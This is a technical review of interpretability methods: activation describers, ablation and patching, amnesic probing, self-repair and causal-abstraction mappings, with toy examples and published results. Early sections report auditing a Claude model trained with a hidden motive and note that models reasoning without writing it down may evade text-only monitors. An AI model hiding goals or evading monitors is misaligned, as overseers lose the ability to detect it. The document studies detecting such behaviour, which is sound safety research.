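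Their results on a word game are stronger evidence. Earlier researchers had fine-tuned 20 copies of Gemma 2 9B to give hints about a secret word without ever stating it. Karvonen and colleagues trained an oracle only on the original Gemma, then gave it the copies' activations on prompts that did not contain the word. It named the secret 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. The oracle had no other source for the secret, so at least some of its answers must have come from changes that fine-tuning made to the copies.

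*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a similar comparison, in which three copies of one model, each fine-tuned on a different secret word, processed the same text. The same NLA gave a different answer for each copy. Only the activations can account for the difference, because the text and the NLA did not change. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, subtracted the original model's activations from those of the fine-tuned copy, which should remove much of what the text contributes to both. The NLA's descriptions of the differences revealed the secret word for most copies. On a harder task, finding signs that fine-tuning on narrow bad advice had changed a model more broadly, their method beat a baseline without access to the model's internals but did worse than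 the best existing methods.

Activation oracles and NLAs pass this test in some cases, while the LatentQA and Patchscopes describers in Li and colleagues' study failed it. But a model fine-tuned to keep a single word secret is an unusually easy case. Karvonen and colleagues call their benchmarks narrow and say that realistic training changes a model in many more ways.

An experiment by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looks similar but leaves the second shortcut open. Their target, a Claude model with a hidden motive, had been trained on synthetic documents about a fictitious Oxford study of errors in reward models. Auditing agents that could use an NLA uncovered this background even without access to the target's training data, and some NLA descriptions named the study. But the researchers had made the NLA from a copy of the same target, so, as they note, its initial weights already implicitly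 encoded information from the documents. This matters a great deal to the claim that a particular activation contained the secret, though it may not matter to an auditor who only wants to learn it.

### A target with nothing to report

The opposite control uses a target that was never trained on the facts. Li and colleagues fine-tuned a describer on an extended set of invented people and gave it activations from an ordinary Llama. The table compares the describer's accuracy, averaged over the six attributes, with the result for a target that had learned the facts.

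| Describer, trained on the invented facts | Target knows the facts | Target does not |
|---|---|---|
| LatentQA | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| Patchscopes | 0.35 | 0.37 |

The describers did at least as well when the target lacked the relevant knowledge as when it had it. The comparison is rough because the two tests may have used different people. Each attribute also had at most ten possible values, so some correct answers were probably lucky guesses. Even so, any knowledge behind the correct answers in the right-hand column cannot have come from the target.

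Jakkli and colleagues instead compared two states of one target model, Qwen3 32B. They gave it problems that were either complete or missing a necessary fact, and found 54 phrases, such as "That means we only need to", that it wrote in both situations. They then gave the oracle only the activations from these phrases and asked whether information was missing. The oracle gave the same classification for both states in 53 of 54 cases, and it never correctly identified the missing information. This suggests that it relied on the words. But the researchers did not show that the activations at these phrases held the difference in a readable form, so there may have been nothing for the oracle to find. A probe that detected the difference on new examples would have ruled this out.

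Researchers have tested sparse autoencoders on networks with randomised weights, but no one seems to have published the equivalent test for describers. It would require training a new describer on the random network's activations. A describer trained on a normal model would probably produce nonsense when given those activations, which would make the real results look better than they are. Random networks preserve much of the identity of their input tokens, so the new describer could learn to recover the text and answer from its own knowledge. Its score would estimate how much a describer can achieve when the target has learned nothing.

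### Does a good reconstruction make a description true?

NLAs have a built-in check that other describers lack, because the reconstructor has to recover the activation from the words. This check rules out descriptions unrelated to the activation, but not text inversion. If the describer quoted the whole input, the reconstructor could run that text through much the same layers that produced the activation and reconstruct the activation well. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues prevent full quotation by using contexts longer than the description can be, though they still see some sentences copied word for word.

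A description can also contain a false statement and still allow a good reconstruction. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) gives the example of a description that links a state to apologetic words such as "sorry", then interprets it as a decision by the model to break bad news gently. The link to those words may be enough to reconstruct the state. The interpretation, which a researcher would care about most, can then be false without lowering the score.

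Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured this for statements about the input, which they could check. Their NLAs made false statements at a substantial rate that stayed roughly flat during training. Deleting a true statement damaged the reconstruction more on average than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to show whether a particular statement was true. The problem may be worse in other models. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) repeated the training on three open models and found that false statements became more common as reconstruction improved. Bazzani and Mossing likewise found that longer training kept improving reconstruction while the descriptions became less informative about a book's period or the method behind a mathematical answer.

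Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also edited descriptions to test whether this changed the target's behaviour. In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 was asked for an odd number, but its prompt mentioned a reward for even ones. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description, passed both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the resulting vectors to the target's activation. The model then gave odd numbers more often. This shows that the reconstructor can turn the edit into a direction that affects the output. The result is weaker evidence that the original description was correct, because adding a "penalty" direction might change the answer even if the model had not been considering the reward. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) similarly distinguishes the reconstructor's sensitivity to a changed claim from the target's own.

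### How far can researchers rely on descriptions?

Some false statements are easy to filter out. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that statements about general themes were more often true than statements about specific details, and that true statements were more likely to recur at neighbouring tokens. Bauer and colleagues asked an oracle for the secret word ten times and accepted an answer only if it came up at least eight times. Precision rose from 46.6% to 94.3%, but only 19.4% of cases passed the filter. Agreement is less useful against the two shortcuts, since a describer that guesses from the text can make the same guess ten times.

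*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) separates describing an activation from answering a question about it. One model turns the activation into text without seeing the question, and a second model answers using only that text and its own knowledge. A researcher can then read the text to check what the answer was based on, except for anything the second model added.

Anthropic already uses NLAs to audit models before release, despite these problems. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues treat the descriptions mainly as a source of hypotheses, which they check with other methods. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from its long-term aim of fully explaining how networks work, towards safety research that should be useful within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that recent models do more of their reasoning without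 writing it down, so monitors that read only the text may miss more. Lindsey argues that this makes it more urgent to improve, test and deploy monitors that inspect activations.

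## Can interventions show that a feature is used?

In an intervention, the researcher changes an activation, lets the rest of the network run, and observes the output, so the result depends on the later layers, unlike a probe's score. An effect on the output is much better evidence that the network uses the feature than a probe's accuracy is. But the intervention shows how the network behaves in an altered state, and researchers usually want to know how it works normally.

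### Removing, patching and adding

Let h be an activation, v a vector of length 1, and v·h the size of h's component along v. Researchers commonly change h in three ways:

removal: h′ = h − (v·h)v

patching: h′ = h + (v·h_source − v·h)v

steering: h′ = h + αv

*Ablation* removes the component along v. Patching replaces it with the component from a run on another input, called the source. Steering adds the same vector, αv, on every input. Researchers also ablate or patch whole parts of a network, such as an attention head. To ablate a head, they replace its output with zeros, its average, or its output on an unrelated text.

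In the two-bit network with h = (a, b) and y = 2a + b, the input (1, 1) gives y = 3. The table shows what happens when a researcher changes the value of a.

| Intervention on a | Activation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 1) | 3 |
| Removal | (0, 1) | 1 |
| Patching from an input with a = −1 | (−1, 1) | −1 |
| Steering with α = 5 | (6, 1) | 13 |

All three interventions show that the output depends on a. If the output were just 2a, the same interventions on b would have no effect. However, only patching gives an activation that the network produces on ordinary inputs, since a is never 0 or 6 on those inputs.

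Removing a component tests whether the network needs it for its usual output, while patching tests whether changing it is enough to change the output as predicted. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026), which argues for stating interpretability claims in causal terms, points out that a successful patch does not show necessity, because other pathways could produce the same behaviour. A successful patch also doesn't show that the patched component is the only one that could be changed to get the same result.

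Steering supports the weaker claim that the researcher can control the output. On ordinary inputs to the two-bit network, the output always has the same sign as a, whatever the value of b. But adding 4 to b makes every output positive, so a researcher who tried only this intervention might conclude that b determines the sign. Patching in the value of b from another input would avoid this mistake, because b would still be +1 or −1 and the sign would not change.

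### Amnesic probing

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used removal to test whether BERT relies on the grammatical properties that probes find in it. They trained a linear classifier to predict a property from BERT's final activations, then projected the activations onto the space where that classifier's weights have no effect. A network can store a property along several directions, so they repeated both steps on what was left until a new classifier did no more than one point better than always guessing the most common label. They then measured how often BERT's word-prediction layer still produced the right word.

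Removing many directions can damage a network regardless of what they encode, so Elazar and colleagues removed an equal number of random directions as a control. With no directions removed, BERT predicted about 94% of the words correctly because each word was in the input. All figures except the number of directions are percentages.

| Property | Most common label | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | Word accuracy after random removal |
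|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 11.4 | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, fine | 13.2 | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, coarse | 31.8 | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entity | 86.1 | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 59.3 | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 58.5 | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Elazar and colleagues found that probes could identify phrase boundaries far better than chance, but removing that information from the model's representations did not reduce its accuracy at predicting words. Removing coarse part-of-speech information lowered accuracy about 28 points more than removing random directions did. They found no correlation between probe accuracy and the effect of removal, though a test on only six properties was unlikely to detect one. The phrase-boundary result is more convincing, because one counterexample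 is enough to show that a property can be extractable without affecting the output.

The conclusion that grammatical relations are important for word prediction is less well supported. BERT's activations have 768 dimensions, so removing 738 directions destroys almost everything, and the random control did nearly as much damage. In a second experiment, which hid the target word as BERT's training does, word accuracy fell to 4.7% with both the real and the random removal. Phrase boundaries looked slightly more relevant in that experiment. Removing information about where phrases end lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.2%, compared with 57.3% for the random control.

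Removing a property can also delete information about other properties that correlate with it. To check this, Elazar and colleagues gave the correct labels back to the word-prediction layer and retrained it. Accuracy recovered completely for coarse parts of speech but reached only 73.8% for grammatical relations, so removing grammatical relations must have deleted other useful information.

Linear projection can also remove too little, because it removes only what a linear classifier can find. In the two-bit network, a linear probe extracts zero bits about the product ab, so the procedure has nothing to remove, although a later nonlinear layer could still compute ab. Similarly, after Elazar and colleagues removed coarse parts of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on later layers could still read them, with accuracy only 6 to 13 points below normal. If removing a property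 from an early layer doesn't change the output, the network may not use the property, or it may have rebuilt it from what remained.

### A patch that opens a dormant pathway

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that a patch along the wrong direction can produce exactly the predicted output. This can happen even though both values come from real inputs, which makes patching seem safer than removal.

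Their example is a network that copies a number. It turns the input x into the activation (x, 0, x) and computes

y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃ = x

The first entry of the activation varies with the input but doesn't affect the output. The second would affect the output but is always zero. The third carries x to the output. Suppose x = 1 and a researcher patches from a run with x = 5, where the activation is (5, 0, 5).

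| What the researcher patches | Activation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| First entry | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second entry | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
| Third entry | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |

The two activations differ by (4, 0, 4), and the component of this difference along (1, 1, 0)/√2 is (2, 2, 0). The patch therefore adds 2 to each of the first two entries. Only the change in the second entry affects the output, which rises by 4. Patching either entry alone has no effect. The patch along this direction works because the direction includes both entries, so a difference in the first entry changes the second, which never changes on ordinary inputs.

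Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small. Given a sentence in which Mary and John visit a shop and John then hands a drink to someone, the model predicts "Mary" as the recipient, the name that has occurred only once. Earlier research had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal the position of the repeated name, and that heads in later layers use this signal to copy the other name. The MLP in layer 8 lies between these heads but seemed to contribute little. Makelov and colleagues nevertheless used distributed alignment search to learn a direction in that MLP's neurons, and patched it between sentences with the names in opposite orders.

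They measured how far each patch reduced the model's preference for the correct name, where 0% means no change and 100% means that the model no longer prefers either name. An MLP's neurons affect the rest of the network only through its output matrix, which turns 3,072 numbers into 768. At least 2,304 dimensions of neuron activity, called the matrix's *null space*, therefore have no effect.

| Patch | Reduction in preference |
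|---|---|
| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% |
| Same direction without its null-space part | 13.5% |
| All of the MLP's neurons | −8% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% |

Most of the effect depended on the part of the direction that cannot influence the output by itself. Patching every neuron, which also changes the learned direction, slightly strengthened the correct answer. In the residual stream, however, removing the part of the direction that the name-copying heads cannot read hardly weakened the effect.

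*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) objects that there is nothing inherently wrong with a direction that includes part of the null space. Activations vary with the input in many directions, including some that later weights ignore, so a faithful description of that variation will usually include some of the ignored directions. The paper shows that even the third entry of the copying network fails the test. Its direction (0, 0, 1) is the sum of a null-space part (0, −0.4, 0.8) and a remainder (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching with only the remainder gives 1.8 instead of 5.

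The general point is correct, but this calculation depends on leaving the remainder shorter than length 1. If we rescale it to length 1, as Makelov and colleagues do, the patch adds (0, 1.6, 0.8) and the output is 5. Rescaling the misleading direction's remainder also gives 5, because the output depends on only one direction, (0, 2, 1), and both remainders lie along it. The copying network is therefore too simple for this test to distinguish a good direction from a bad one. Makelov and colleagues note that rotating the network's activation would swap the two directions' roles, so the example assumes that the individual entries are meaningful units.

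Wu and colleagues also criticise the evidence from GPT-2. The MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a failure to find any relevant structure. They found a residual-stream direction that changed it in about 70% of cases. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components contribute to this signal, so a component that shifts the model's preference by half is important even if it rarely changes the answer alone. In Makelov and colleagues' second experiment, on factual recall, the patches did change answers, but they learned each direction from one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues reasonably object that such a direction may not generalise.

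Makelov and colleagues found an even more effective direction in GPT-2 after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers. This is the best evidence that the original patch was misleading, and it does not depend on the null space. Finding such a direction in a trained MLP is therefore little evidence that training put it there, even though a trained MLP might contain two pathways that normally cancel and that a patch along one direction could separate. Makelov and colleagues recommend searching in the residual stream, since no earlier component at that position can bypass it. This removes one source of error, but *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a related problem in which the direction that affects the output is already active on ordinary inputs.

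### Activations the network never reaches

The misleading patch in the copying network produces (3, 2, 1), although every natural activation has zero as its middle coordinate. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* that interventions often create such *divergent* activations. For example, if natural activations fill a circle of radius 1, taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle. They prove that patching single coordinates can produce activations outside the natural region unless that region is a box aligned with the axes. They also found divergent activations in language models when using three common methods: adding the average difference between two classes, replacing activations with sparse-autoencoder reconstructions, and distributed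 alignment search.

Divergence can be harmless. Later layers give the same results if the direction in which an activation is unusual does not affect them, or if they use only the sign of a variable and the intervention gives it the right sign but an unusual size. Whether the divergence matters depends on the claim, because a change that does not affect the final output may still alter an intermediate layer that the researcher wants to explain.

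Grant and colleagues construct a small network in which divergence is misleading. It has three ReLU units:

u₁ = ReLU(0.75x₁ + 0.25x₂ + 0.5x₄ − 0.5)

u₂ = ReLU(x₂ − 0.5)

u₃ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − x₄)

The network answers "A" if the sum of the units' activations is positive. The researcher subtracts the average class B activation from the average class A activation and adds the difference, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to each class B activation.

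| Activation | u₁ | u₂ | u₃ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Class A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Class B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Class B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First class B activation, changed | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second class B activation, changed | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both changed activations produce the answer "A", as the researcher predicted. But in the first case the answer comes entirely from u₃, which is inactive on every natural input, so the intervention produces "A" in a way that the network never does on those inputs.

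The effects of a divergent activation may also appear only in some contexts. Grant and colleagues add a third answer, "C", and a context signal to the network. With the first changed activation, the network still answers "A" when this signal is weak, but it answers "C" when the signal is 0.9. No natural activation would lead to "C" at that strength, but a researcher who tested only weak signals would miss the problem.

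One safeguard is to compare the units that become active after an intervention with those active on natural inputs. Another is to keep the changed activation close to natural ones. Grant and colleagues did this by training alignment maps with a penalty on the distance between each patched activation and the average of natural activations that have the intended values. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, a small penalty reduced divergence without making the patches less accurate. On synthetic data, alignments trained with a version of the penalty also worked better on groups of classes absent from training.

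However, an average of natural activations may not be natural. In the three-unit network, the average of the two class A activations is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0). All three units are zero at that point, so the network doesn't classify it as "A". Grant and colleagues acknowledge that their penalty reduces the risk of activating hidden pathways but cannot eliminate it.

### Compensation by other components

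Interventions can also hide a component's role. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ablated the layers of a 7-billion-parameter language model one at a time on 1,209 factual prompts and compared two measures of each layer's importance. The *direct effect* is what the layer adds to the score of the model's top answer, with everything else held fixed. The *total effect* is how much that score changes when later layers can respond to the ablation.

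In most layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, even though an ablation might be expected to also disrupt the layers that depend on the missing output. After the ablation of one attention layer, a later one often contributed more than usual. Some late MLPs, which normally lower the score of the top answer, lowered it less. In the middle layers, these changes together restored about 70% of the lost score.

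*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) found the same effect for individual attention heads in several families of models, on text like that used in training. If a head adds 0.5 to the score of the correct word but ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2, other parts of the model have compensated for 0.3. The amount of compensation varied greatly between tokens, and sometimes the model did better without the head.

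Compensation can occur without a backup component. Suppose one component adds 1 to a score and a later component responds by subtracting 0.7. Ablating the earlier component removes both contributions, so the score falls by only 0.3.

Normalisation can also compensate for removing a head. Suppose the final activation is (8, 6), which has length 10, and the score is the first entry divided by the length, or 0.8. If a head contributed (4, 3), its direct effect is 0.4. Replacing its output with zeros leaves (4, 3), which has length 5, so the score is still 0.8. Rushing and Nanda attribute roughly 30% of the compensation to normalisation, but treat this figure as only a rough guide. They suggest holding the normalisation factor fixed during an ablation and avoiding replacement with zeros, which can change the activation's length considerably.

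A small effect from ablation is poor evidence that a network doesn't use a component. The component may affect the output in the normal run even if the rest of the network can produce nearly the same output without it. Holding later layers fixed reveals the component's direct effect but misses any effect it has through those layers. A large effect can also mislead, because ablation may push later layers into states they never normally enter.

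### Which claims does the evidence support?

Joshi and colleagues organise these problems using a scheme from causal inference that separates observation, intervention and counterfactuals. They illustrate it with a model that refuses harmful requests.

| Evidence | Claim it supports | Claim it does not support |
|---|---|---|
| A layer's activations predict refusal | Refusal is decodable from this layer | This layer computes refusal |
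| Changing the activations changes how often the model refuses | This change affects refusal under the tested conditions | This is the mechanism of refusal, or the change will work on new attacks |
| A particular change would have made the model refuse a request that it answered | The change would have caused refusal in that run | The change would work on other requests |

Joshi and colleagues also compared the wording of 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers with the evidence behind them. About half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed, which they mostly blame on the field's unsettled vocabulary. The result depends on how the annotators interpreted ordinary verbs. For example, they treated "encodes" as possibly implying a counterfactual claim, while many researchers use it only to mean that a probe can recover a property. The result therefore shouldn't be read as a rate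 of false findings.

They are arguably too pessimistic in calling counterfactuals largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. A researcher can rerun a neural network on the same prompt with one activation changed, whereas a doctor cannot both give a patient a drug and withhold it at the same time. McGrath and colleagues make the related point that researchers know a network's causal structure down to the individual parameters. It is therefore easy to check a claim about what a specific change to an activation would have done in a specific run, as long as the researcher says whether later layers may respond to the change.

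It is much harder to check whether the model would have refused if it had recognised the request as harmful. Before running that experiment, a researcher has to know which change to the activation corresponds to recognising harm and nothing else. The researcher cannot identify that change by rerunning the network, and a change that produces a refusal may do so through a pathway unrelated to harm.

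## Can a flexible mapping make any network appear to run any algorithm?

*Causal abstraction* is a framework for testing whether a network runs a particular algorithm. A researcher changes a variable in the algorithm, makes the corresponding change in the network, and checks whether both give the same output. Researchers usually train a mapping to find which changes to the network's activations correspond to which variables. With a flexible enough mapping, a network can pass the test even if it does nothing like the algorithm.

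### Swapping a variable between two inputs

In the simplest form of causal abstraction, each variable of the algorithm corresponds to its own group of neurons. But networks often spread a variable over many neurons. Researchers therefore use an alignment map φ to express the activation in new coordinates, and assign some of these coordinates to each variable. The map must be invertible so that researchers can change the coordinates and then convert them back into an activation.

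Geiger, Wu and colleagues introduced *distributed alignment search* (DAS), which learns such a map, in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2024). The researcher chooses an algorithm, decides how many coordinates each variable gets, and repeats these steps:

1. Pick two inputs, a base and a source.
2. Run the algorithm on the base, but give one variable the value it has on the source. The result is the predicted output.
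3. Run the network on both inputs and apply φ to the two activations at the chosen layer.
4. Replace the variable's coordinates in the base with those from the source, apply φ⁻¹, and run the remaining layers.
5. Adjust φ, but not the network, to make the predicted output more likely.

The swapped activation is

h′ = φ⁻¹(the variable's coordinates from the source, all other coordinates from the base)

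*Interchange-intervention accuracy* (IIA) is how often the network gives the predicted output on swaps outside the training data.

The original method uses only rotations, so each new coordinate is a direction in activation space. This assumes the linear representation hypothesis. But the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require φ to be linear, and nonlinear codes such as onion representations are a reason to allow other maps.

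### The two-bit network in new coordinates

The two-bit network, with activation (a, b) and output y = 2a + b, shows what can go wrong. Suppose a researcher proposes an algorithm that first computes the product c = ab and then computes

y = 2a + ac

This gives the right output on every input because ac = a²b = b. The researcher uses the alignment map φ(a, b) = (a, ab), whose inverse turns (a, c) back into (a, ac). The table shows some swaps of c.

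| Base | Source | c from the source | Activation after the swap | Network's output | Algorithm's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (1, −1) | −1 | (1, −1) | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | (−1, 1) | −1 | (1, −1) | 1 | 1 |
| (−1, 1) | (1, 1) | 1 | (−1, −1) | −3 | −3 |
| (−1, −1) | (1, −1) | −1 | (−1, 1) | −1 | −1 |

The other twelve pairs work too. If c′ is the source's product, the swap produces the activation (a, ac′), and the network outputs 2a + ac′, as the algorithm predicts. The IIA is 100%, although nothing in the network computes ab. The alignment map multiplies a and b before the swap, and its inverse multiplies a and c′ to get a new b, which the network then uses as usual. Every swap also produces one of the network's four natural activations, so a check for unnatural activations would find nothing wrong.

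No linear map achieves this. If φ is linear and the researcher swaps one coordinate, the source affects the new output only through a weighted sum of its a and b, but the algorithm requires the output to depend on their product. A linear probe failed to extract ab for much the same reason.

The same network also fits a third algorithm, which stores b and c and computes y = 2bc + b. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025) listed the possible explanations of small networks that compute Boolean functions. They found that several algorithms could align with one network, and that one algorithm could align with different subspaces of the same network. A perfect IIA therefore doesn't show that an algorithm is the only one that fits, and a researcher who tests only one algorithm will not notice the others.

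### Why a perfect map exists

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this can happen with almost any network if nothing restricts φ. Their theorem has five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, meaning that one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. This is true of text and digital images.
- Different inputs give different activations at every layer.
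- At every layer, each possible answer has some activation that would make the later layers clearly prefer it.
- The network is large enough to give each variable its own neuron, in an order that follows the algorithm's steps, with at least one neuron to spare in every layer.
- The network gives the right answer on every input.

Under these assumptions, every algorithm that solves the task has an invertible map with an IIA of 100%, even if the researcher swaps several variables at once.

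The assumptions are fairly mild for language models. Nikolaou and colleagues' theorem about prompts and activations supports the second assumption, and Sutter and colleagues prove a similar result for randomly initialised transformers. The third can fail because the last layer of a language model may be unable to make some tokens the top choice, but Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that this is rare in practice. Because of the last assumption, the theorem shows only that a network that solves a task matches every algorithm for that task, which is a narrower claim than the slogan "any network, any algorithm".

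The idea of the proof is that φ can work as a lookup table. In the two-bit network, φ could replace each natural activation with an arbitrary code that repeats one number:

| Activation | Code |
|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (10, 10) |
| (1, −1) | (20, 20) |
| (−1, 1) | (30, 30) |
| (−1, −1) | (40, 40) |

Each coordinate alone now identifies the input, so it determines the value of every variable in any algorithm. If the first coordinate stands for c, swapping it from (−1, 1) into (1, 1) gives the mixed code (30, 10). The algorithm predicts an output of 1, because a = 1 in the base and c = −1 in the source. No natural activation has the code (30, 10), so φ⁻¹ can map it to any unused activation with 2h₁ + h₂ = 1, such as (0.5, 0). There are only twelve mixed codes, and infinitely many activations give each output, so an unused activation is always available. The same construction would work if the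 algorithm predicted other outputs for these codes.

The general proof does this layer by layer. The spare neurons carry information about earlier variables, so later layers can reflect earlier swaps. The last assumption is necessary because swapping an input with itself leaves the activation unchanged, so no map can then correct the network's ordinary answer if it is wrong.

φ⁻¹ therefore stores all of the algorithm's answers. Sutter and colleagues accept that this is an extreme form of overfitting. Building the map requires complete knowledge of the network and the algorithm, and the theorem does not show that anyone could learn such a map from a limited number of examples, or that it would work on new ones.

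### What trained maps can match

To find out, they trained nonlinear alignment maps made from reversible residual networks, which are designed to be easy to invert. In the first task, a small MLP receives four vectors and must determine whether the statements "the first two are equal" and "the last two are equal" are both true or both false. The MLP was over 99% accurate.

One algorithm for this task computes both equalities and then compares them. With linear maps, its IIA fell substantially in the MLP's third layer, as in the original work on DAS, which could suggest that the network had already combined the two equalities by that point. With a ten-layer nonlinear map, IIA was nearly perfect in all three layers, so the apparent location of the variables depended on the map. The most complex maps reached more than 80% IIA on an MLP with random weights, where guessing would give about 50%.

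Nonlinear maps did not fit another algorithm, which keeps a copy of the first vector and works out the answer from it in one step. Its IIA stayed around 50% with every kind of map. When Sutter and colleagues trained the nonlinear map on 1,000 swaps, it could memorise them and fitted more than 99%, but 1.28 million swaps were too many to memorise, and it fitted no more than 55%. A trained map is therefore less powerful than the theorem's ideal map and can still be used to distinguish some algorithms.

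A more worrying result comes from networks whose algorithm the researchers had chosen. The task involves three equalities, P, Q and R, and the answer is true if Q holds together with P or R. One algorithm computes "P and Q" and "Q and R" separately and returns true if either holds. The other computes "P or R" and combines it with Q. The team trained one MLP to hold the variables of the first algorithm in particular neurons, and another to do the same for the second. These are the approximate IIAs from the second layer on:

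| Network trained to use | Algorithm tested | Linear map | Nonlinear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| "P and Q", "Q and R" | The same | 100% | Nearly 100% |
| "P and Q", "Q and R" | "P or R", Q | 75% | Nearly 100% |
| "P or R", Q | The same | 100% | 100% |
| "P or R", Q | "P and Q", "Q and R" | 65% | 100% |

The linear map identified the right algorithm in both networks. The nonlinear map fitted both algorithms almost equally well, so its score did not indicate which one the researchers had trained the network to use.

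### Language models that cannot do the task

The team also tested Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on the task of naming the recipient in a sentence. For example, after "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", the answer is "Juana". The algorithm uses its one variable to record whether the giver was named first or second, then outputs the other name.

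A nonlinear map reached 100% IIA on randomly initialised models of every size, even though these models had learned nothing about language. The two smallest models couldn't do the task even after training. The algorithm still aligned with them, but less well than with their randomly initialised versions.

This goes beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task. When the swap is between two different sentences, the map can probably move the activation to a point where the network gives the right answer. A swap between a sentence and itself would have exposed the problem, because the map can't change the activation in that case and the network would have given its usual wrong answers. For the same reason, reporting the network's ordinary accuracy next to its IIA is an easy safeguard.

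For the largest model, Sutter and colleagues repeated the test at checkpoints throughout training. The model started to learn the task at around step 3,000. An eight-layer map had nearly perfect IIA at every checkpoint, including the randomly initialized one. Maps with one or two layers reached perfect IIA only as training went on. Linear maps came close to perfect IIA only for the fully trained model, and their IIA rose roughly in step with the model's accuracy.

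Sutter and colleagues suspect that IIA reflects what the model has learned when the map is linear, but what the map itself has learned when it has eight layers. They say they cannot justify this formally. The linear map may also have learned part of the task, since its IIA was sometimes higher than the model's accuracy.

A different split of the data gives better evidence. The training and test sentences in the main experiment were different, but the same names appeared in both. A map could therefore memorise how to make the model produce "Juana" or "Kristi", much as a probe can memorise the random tag of "cat" in a control task. When the team used different names for training and testing, even complex maps could no longer align the algorithm with the random model. On the trained model, the nonlinear map was still perfect and the linear map still did reasonably well. (The main text of the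 paper describes this as a failure of the learned map in general, but the detailed results show it only for the random model.)

Tests on unseen names distinguished the trained model from the random one, which tests on ordinary sentences had not done. This doesn't show that the trained model uses the proposed variable, since a nonlinear map might also match other algorithms on new names. A failed search is also hard to interpret, because training a map could stall for thousands of steps and then suddenly succeed. In one of five training runs of the 410-million-parameter model, no map aligned with the trained model even though the model could do the task. Sutter and colleagues suspect they had not trained the map well enough.

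### Why linear maps are not safe either

Going back to linear maps would not rule out misleading results. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter and colleagues show that a linear map can join two unrelated directions in a network, one that separates the inputs by some property and one that changes the output. The map reads the first and writes to the second, so the property seems to control the output.

The main example is a search for a feature by which the gender of a sentence's subject determines whether the verb is singular or plural, so that "the man" takes "is" and "the woman" takes "are". The example is deliberately absurd, since English has no such rule.

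A small invented network shows how a linear map can find one anyway. Its activation is (g, n). The entry g is −1 for a masculine subject and +1 for a feminine one, and it has no effect on the output. The entry n is −1 for all these sentences because their subjects are singular, and the network would output "are" if n were positive. Changing only g for "the man" moves the activation from (−1, −1) to (1, −1), and the network still outputs "is".

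Suppose the alignment map now uses the coordinates g and n − 2g. For "the man", these are −1 and 1. Swapping in g = 1 from "the woman" while holding n − 2g at 1 changes n to 3, and the network writes "are". The reverse swap changes n to −5, and the network writes "is". Swaps between subjects of the same gender change nothing. Gender now appears to control the verb, but only because the map holds n − 2g fixed, so changing g also changes n.

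The general formula for swapping one coordinate of a linear map is

h′ = h_base + [r · (h_source − h_base)] w

where r is the direction the map reads and w is the direction it writes. In the example, r = (1, 0) and w = (1, 2). The only requirement is that r · w = 1, so w can include any amount of a direction that r ignores.

A rotation has less freedom because r and w must be the same direction. In the example, a rotation can raise n by at most 1, from −1 to 0, which isn't enough to change the verb. But if g were −3 for masculine and +3 for feminine subjects, a rotation could read and write along (1, 1)/√2. The swap would then turn (−3, −1) into (0, 2), and the network would write "are". Sutter and colleagues prove versions of the result for both kinds of map. A rotation needs the inputs' differences in the irrelevant property to be large relative to how far the activation must move to change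 the output. A general linear map can amplify a small difference, so it mainly needs inputs of the same class to lie close together.

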